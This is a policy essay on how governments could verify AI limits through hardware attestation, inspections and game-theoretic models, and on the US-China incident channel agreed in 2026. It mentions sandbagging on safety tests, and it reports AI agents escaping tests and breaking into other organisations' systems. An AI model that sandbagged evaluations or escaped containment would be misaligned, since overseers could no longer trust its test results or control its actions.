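1. Trusted hardware in the company's data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and models that the chips process. The fingerprint matches only that material but does not reveal it.
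2. Later the company sends the same material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the fingerprint, so the company cannot substitute a harmless model for a dangerous one.
4. They then test whether the company kept to the rules, and tell the other government only the result. The tests can stay secret too, so that the company cannot prepare for them.

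This is the INF sensor in digital form. Like the device at the factory gate, it answers one question and hides the rest.

Parts of the system exist. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. Companies use it to protect commercial secrets, but researchers don't yet know whether it can withstand a determined intelligence agency. The alternative is to put recording devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and deploy these devices in as little as several months of focused work, partly because the devices don't need the most advanced chips. But they leave open how much a large system would cost and how long it would take, and nobody has built the neutral data centre.

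Building new security features into AI chips would take longer. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to cooperate, and the new chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of all AI chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a government would find it hard to prove that the new feature wasn't also a spying device.

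Recording devices can't reveal a data centre that its owner never declared, so governments would still have to look for secret sites with satellites, electricity data and spies. A hidden site would also need chips that had gone missing from the registry. Older chips and powerful gaming processors make secret sites harder to find. A treaty that exempts this hardware is much easier to carry out but leaves some AI work outside the rules.

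Safety tests have a different weakness. Even if a government knows it has the right model and an honest result, the model may perform worse in a test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems in evaluating models. A limit on training compute would therefore be easier to check than a promise that a model is safe.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party to reduce the risk from inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as possible models for AI. An AI inspectorate would have to do better than the inspectors in Iraq at keeping intelligence officers out. Governments can also prepare for inspections on their own. Harack and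 colleagues advise them to keep AI chips and secret military equipment in separate buildings, so that they can admit inspectors later without exposing the equipment.

### Who would trust the device?

A device that proves an American company's honesty to Beijing has to convince Chinese engineers that it contains no American back door, and the same problem exists in reverse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers this problem for a proposed processor that would sit beside each AI chip and either report what the chip does or block forbidden uses. Countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to one another. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock unless both processors gave the same answer. This might raise the extra cost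 from about 5 percent of the device's cost to about 10 percent.

Inspectors would also have to catch devices altered in the factory. Suppose they pick one device in a thousand at random and take it apart. If a cheater has altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. For 10,000 devices it is above 99.99 percent. A country that wanted to train a forbidden frontier model on altered chips would therefore almost certainly be caught, if the inspectors could recognise an altered device. Random sampling is almost useless against theft, however, because Aarne and Petrie note that a single altered device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of finding that one is only 0.1 percent.

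If a treaty relies on devices that only report on chips, both sides could turn their chips to forbidden work overnight, so the end of the treaty could set off a very fast race. If it relies on devices that block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around the block gains a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips are still blocked. Aarne and Petrie think the risk of such a workaround could make states reluctant to sign.

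### How quickly must someone notice?

Aarne and Petrie also calculate when a state gains by cheating. In their model, two states are keeping an agreement, which is worth 1 to each. If one cheats and the other finds out, both race. Winning the race is worth more than 1, while losing it or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Let *U* be the value of winning, *w* the cheater's chance of winning if there is no disaster, and *d* the chance of disaster. Cheating is then worth *U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* on average, and a state should keep the agreement if this is less than 1.

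Suppose the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 2, and a cheater that gets a long head start wins 70 percent of the time. Cheating is worth 1.4 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance of disaster, so it is better than keeping the agreement unless *d* is above about 29 percent. If the other side notices almost at once, the cheater has no head start and wins only half the time. Cheating is then worth 1 − *d*, so the cheater gains nothing even if there is no danger, and does worse than under the agreement if there is any.

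The table gives the chance of disaster above which keeping the agreement is better.

| Cheater's chance of winning | If winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always better | Any risk above 0% |
| 60% | Always better | 17% |
| 70% | 5% | 29% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |

Fast detection therefore matters most for leaders who don't believe the warnings about AI, since they may still keep an agreement if cheating would bring no head start. Verification can partly make up for disagreement about the danger.

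Aarne and Petrie think it is reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that a race would carry at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 74 percent. They also say that cheating is never worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1/*U*, where *U* is the value of winning, but this matches their own formula only when *U* is 2. The correct limit is 1 − 1/*U*. If *U* is 1.5, the limit is 33 percent, not 67 percent.

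The result depends on treating defeat as no better than disaster, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. Suppose defeat is worth 0.2 instead of 0, and winning is still worth 2. A cheater with a 70 percent chance of winning gains if the risk of disaster is below about 32 percent. Even with quick detection, it gains if the risk is below 9 percent. If defeat stays at 0 but disaster is worth −1, the 32 percent threshold falls to 17 percent, and quick detection again removes any gain. The model therefore supports faster detection but doesn't show how fast it needs to be. Nobody has measured how a week's or a month's head start would change the odds in a real AI race.

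The model also shows why the country in front may refuse to sign. Suppose the United States thinks it would win an open race 80 percent of the time, and values winning at 2 and an equal agreement at 1. It would prefer the agreement only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 38 percent. China could lower that threshold by offering concessions. If they raised the agreement's value to the United States from 1 to 1.25, the threshold would fall to about 22 percent.

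### Research that rivals can share

Governments that are not ready to sign a limit can still work on tools for checking compliance with one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which joint research would give a rival little to exploit. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or let the rival plant hidden flaws.

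They find that research on verification and writing shared rules and standards carry less risk than other kinds of work. A method that proves how much compute a company used does not make anyone's AI better. A partner could try to build in a back door that let it fake compliance, but developers can reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared rules and standards mostly organise what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which details to report, and how to store model weights securely, without either side revealing its defences.

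Joint testing is riskier because evaluators judge how dangerous a model is by bringing out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests of hacking ability might also reveal weaknesses in a country's computer networks. Sharing computers and software is also risky because they have too many other uses and a partner could tamper with them. Some cooperation is still possible in both areas. Tests for false or biased answers, for example, give away much less than tests of hacking ability.

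The United States and the Soviet Union did similar work during the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their measurement methods, which helped later agreements on testing.

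AI safety methods are not always easy to separate from the technology itself. Training models on human feedback made them both better behaved and more useful, so sharing the method would have helped a rival commercially. American and Chinese researchers already work together despite such concerns. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 more foreign co-authors of American AI safety papers have come from China than from any other country, though Americans write most of these papers without foreign partners.

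Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of each kind of work but not the benefits. Timing strengthens the case for starting with verification. If Harack and colleagues are right that governments need years to build a system for checking data centres, those that wait for a crisis before starting may want a limit on AI but be unable to check whether others are keeping to it.

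## What have the United States, China and Europe agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents. They have not agreed on any limit that would require inspections. Europe has signed broader declarations, some with both powers, but does not take part in their bilateral talks. None of these agreements is a treaty, and the American and Chinese governments often describe the same meeting differently.

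### Before 2026

The Bletchley Declaration, from a British summit in November 2023, was the first text that all three accepted. In it, the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. They took on no specific duties, so the declaration would be hard to break.

Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. One explanation, from Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, is that China treated the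 talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised discussion of security risks. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

The clearest promise between the United States and China came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise required no change in American policy, which already kept a person in that decision, and neither side can check what the other has built into its command systems.

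Western governments split over the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. France and the EU signed it, as did China, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. On the flight out of Beijing, he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When asked which ones, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026)).

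Four days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That is a firmer commitment than "possibly working together", but it is only a commitment to talk. Neither man gave a date or an agenda.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained that month why Washington was willing to talk. He did not think there would be any discussions if China were ahead in AI, and he wanted to put American best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). His account is compatible with the models in which the leading country has the least reason to sign an agreement, because those models concern limits on development,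 which would reduce its lead. The leader gives up very little by talking, and its lead may help it set the terms.

### Washington, September 2026

Most preparation for the next summit took place in trade negotiations. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations the weekend before Xi's visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on setting up a channel for incidents.

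On 24 September, the main day of the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's opening remarks that day do not fit this well, because he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. But he publicly proposed no particular rule, so Trump may have been right that China was not asking for one.

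At the summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use Trump's new term for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence", as Chinese officials still do. The difference could matter if the two sides ever write detailed rules, because "super intelligence incident" might seem to exclude an accident with an ordinary model.

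The United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw this emphasis on lower-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents.

### What would set off an alert?

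The governments announced the incident channel before deciding how to use it. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough, or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives the reason. People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very short, so the two countries left the details for November. They still had to settle:

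- which incidents a government has to report
- how soon it has to report them
- what information it has to share
- what happens if it fails to report

Yuyuan Tantian adds a more basic question about what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. Reports of the September agreement also do not name the offices that would send and receive the alerts.

The definition of a reportable incident matters in cases like that of the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If governments had to report only harm to the other country, Washington could have kept quiet, because an American company's models had attacked another company based in the United States. If they had to report any serious loss of control, Washington would have had to warn Beijing. To do that, it would have needed to find out in time, and no federal law requires developers to tell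 the government about such incidents. California does require large developers to report them to the state. California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation first while Washington moved slowly.

Even with clear rules, a government might prefer to hide an accident. Suppose the sender of a warning loses 2 points, through embarrassment and revealed secrets, and the receiver gains 10. If each side has one accident per round and always reports it, each gains a net 8 points per round. A side that hides an accident avoids losing 2 points, but if the rival finds out, the warning channel collapses and both lose all later gains. If the channel otherwise has a 50 percent chance of surviving each round, those later gains are worth 8 points on average. Reporting an accident is then the better choice if the chance that the rival would discover it anyway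 is above 25 percent. If the channel has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round, the later gains are worth 32 points and the threshold falls to about 6 percent.

Governments have a good reason to report an AI agent that breaks into a rival's computers, because the rival will probably notice anyway. A rival may never hear of an accident that stays inside a laboratory. Governments are therefore least likely to use the channel to report near misses, although developers in both countries could learn a lot from them.

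The channel may be most useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. If an escaped American model attacked Chinese power stations, China might think the United States had ordered the attack. An American official could call to say it was an accident and explain how to stop the attack. But a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing, so a warning is much more believable if it comes before any damage.

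A quarrel unrelated to AI could also interrupt the new channel between the United States and China, perhaps when the two governments most need it. In August 2022, China suspended several military and climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

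### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the dialogue (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). Two weeks later Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, still described the dialogue as set for November.

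The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have replaced a separate session, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But the presidents also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they were unlikely to settle details such as within how many hours a government must report an escaped model.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Their governments' accounts of the meeting overlap on human control of AI but on little else.

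| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" | Xinhua's report does not mention them |
| Human control | Bessent said people must be involved in major military decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning armed forces |
| Cooperation on safety | Bessent had said beforehand that he expected to exchange methods for testing models before release | Xi called for closer communication and coordination against safety risks |

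Trump and Xi shared a favorable opinion of minimum guardrails for AI, but there is no sign that they agreed on a rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish them, but Trump told NBC only that he and Xi thought such guardrails were good to have. When NBC asked what "minimum" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, which B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026) confirms from a Reuters report. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation that would suppress the technology and would not allow such regulation.

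The next day, Bessent described a more definite understanding between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC that under it, people must always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without a person being involved, which is narrower than a rule covering every military decision.

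China's official account confirms neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole. Xi's general statement about human control is consistent with Bessent's report, so Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing did not want to publicise. But in a dispute, the United States could not cite a text that China had accepted, as it could with the 2024 nuclear promise.

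The military agreement, as Bessent describes it, would also demand little. American policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander who spends only seconds approving each of a thousand targets chosen by an AI system is still involved in the decision. An operation does not have to be major to start a war, since a single drone firing on a ship might be enough.

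Earlier, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a written declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but the United States and China did not. A private understanding between their presidents leaves both governments more freedom than the declaration would have.

### How far do the promises bind?

A promise restrains a government more if both sides have published the same words, if the words are precise, and if somebody could notice a breach.

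| Step | What the governments promised | Published by both sides? | Could the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To study frontier risks together | Yes | Hardly, because the promise is so general |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | To keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Not from outside |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | China announced the talks, while Trump spoke of guardrails | Yes, if no talks followed |
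| Washington, September 2026 | To hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel | Yes | Yes for the dialogue, only sometimes for a hidden incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | To involve people in major military decisions | No, only Bessent reported it | Not from outside |

The September agreement is the most practical of the five because it gives the two governments a way to call each other. It is also the easiest to test, since either side can call and see whether the other answers. The promises about weapons cover greater dangers, but each government has to trust the other to keep them.

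A nonbinding promise can still affect what officials do. A Chinese or American officer who objects to an autonomous weapon can now cite their president's statement. This helps most when the government is undecided about the weapon, and hardly at all when it has already decided to build it.

### What moved the governments?

Bessent's statements in May suggest that concern about hacking was an early American motive. He mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, and said he expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses before attackers could use them, and Chinese banks face the same kind of attack.

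More incidents followed in the summer, when models from three American companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That rise gave both governments a reason to keep talking, but it came too late to explain the decision in May to hold talks or much of the September agreement.

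Fear of the same attacks can also intensify the rivalry. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If each government blames the other's models, the attacks give both a reason to move faster as well as to exchange warnings.

ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that warnings from AI companies and their staff helped create the conditions for the Washington talks. Sam Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, and OpenAI called for secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share warnings. One of Anthropic's leading safety researchers put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent. Altman and other executives attended the state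 dinner for Xi.

American voters are worried too. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. The next month, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. But the timing suggests that public opinion had little influence on Trump. In September, weeks before the elections, he still called warnings about AI a hoax. He first spoke of "minimum guardrails" as something both leaders wanted after his party had lost both chambers of Congress. The loss may not have prompted this, since he had already talked about guardrails in May.

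Trade explains the form the cooperation took better than it explains why the two countries chose AI as the subject. Bessent leads both the trade talks and the AI talks, and the two presidents met so often in 2026 largely because they had tariffs to negotiate. In Washington they extended a trade truce by two months, to January 2027, and kept working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods from each side. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that American officials were still pressing China about rare earths and farm purchases about two weeks before Shenzhen. An agreement to exchange warnings gave both presidents something to announce and required little of either. By October their officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape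 AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

There is no evidence that either government made trade concessions to get the AI agreements, or AI concessions to get trade agreements. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement over chips. The two governments seem able to discuss AI safety during their dispute over chips, as long as the safety talks require little of either.

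Officials probably chose incidents as a subject because the danger is shared, and the trade talks gave them the occasion. If so, the channel is fragile because it is part of a relationship that depends on a temporary truce, and the danger from AI would remain if the truce ended.

### Europe and the United Nations

Europe is not part of the dialogue or the incident channel, although an escaped AI system could reach its hospitals and banks as easily as American or Chinese ones. The EU will still learn of some incidents, because its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models on its market to report serious ones. But it has no similar right to know what the United States tells China. France's Paris Call and Britain's Manchester Compact both include sharing or reporting of incidents, which could fill part of the gap. However, neither the United States nor China has joined the Paris Call,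 and the Manchester Compact is still only a proposal.

The United Nations is the main forum that includes everyone. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It also created a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI every year, roughly as the UN's climate panel does for global warming. The AI panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its work excludes military AI. But its members come from many countries and do not answer to Washington or Beijing, so it could still help with the disagreement that most weakens the case for restraint, which is about how likely a disaster is.

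The United States and China treat the UN very differently. In September 2025 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, while China and most of Europe voted in favour. Three days after the Washington summit ended, China's foreign ministry welcomed more talks with the United States but repeated that the UN should have the central role, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. China has a practical reason to prefer the UN, where it can count on the support of many developing countries, while the United States would be bargaining away a lead that it holds alone.

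In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on AI's risks. On 23 November the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing those risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press countries to meet the deadline. Trump had rejected global regulation of AI four days before Guterres's call, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

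### Is limited engagement worth having?

People who favour small steps argue that rivals can reduce a shared danger without friendship or a treaty. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She wants practical cooperation alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while frontier systems caused more and more incidents. On this view, exchanging warnings is worthwhile even if both countries keep racing, because it reduces the damage from accidents.

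American sceptics see China as a rival that is catching up. In June, Bessent himself said America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described the contest as one between a superhero and a supervillain (Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026)). People who hold this view may fear that talks will help China learn American methods or win relief from chip controls. According to Brookings, the two governments still have to settle how the dialogue relates to export controls, along with questions about open-source models and China's access to American AI.

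The worry about sharing testing methods has some basis. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models, and Bucknall and colleagues consider joint testing one of the riskier kinds of cooperation. The governments could begin with warnings and common definitions, and leave tests of models' hacking ability until later.

Other sceptics doubt that small steps will lead to larger ones. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. If she is right, the channel may remain the most they can agree on.

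A simple calculation supports that doubt. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state should hold back once it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. Suppose Washington puts that chance at 20 percent. It thinks the probability that China would want an incident channel is 90 percent if China is willing to hold back and 80 percent if China is bent on racing. China's agreement to the channel then raises Washington's estimate only to 22 percent, which is still below the threshold. Accepting inspectors would be far better evidence. If a China willing to hold back would admit them with a probability of 60 percent and one bent on racing with a probability of 10 percent, their admission would raise the estimate from 20 to 60 percent, well above the threshold.

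A state that is racing can easily send warnings, so they are weak evidence that it would accept limits. But if the United States gave China a detailed account of how a model had escaped, Chinese officials who doubted the danger would have evidence from a government with every reason to keep it secret. That could change how they rank the outcomes, which matters more than a small change in trust.

Abiri, in Caixin, calls the Washington agreement a good first step, but points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are also up for decision.
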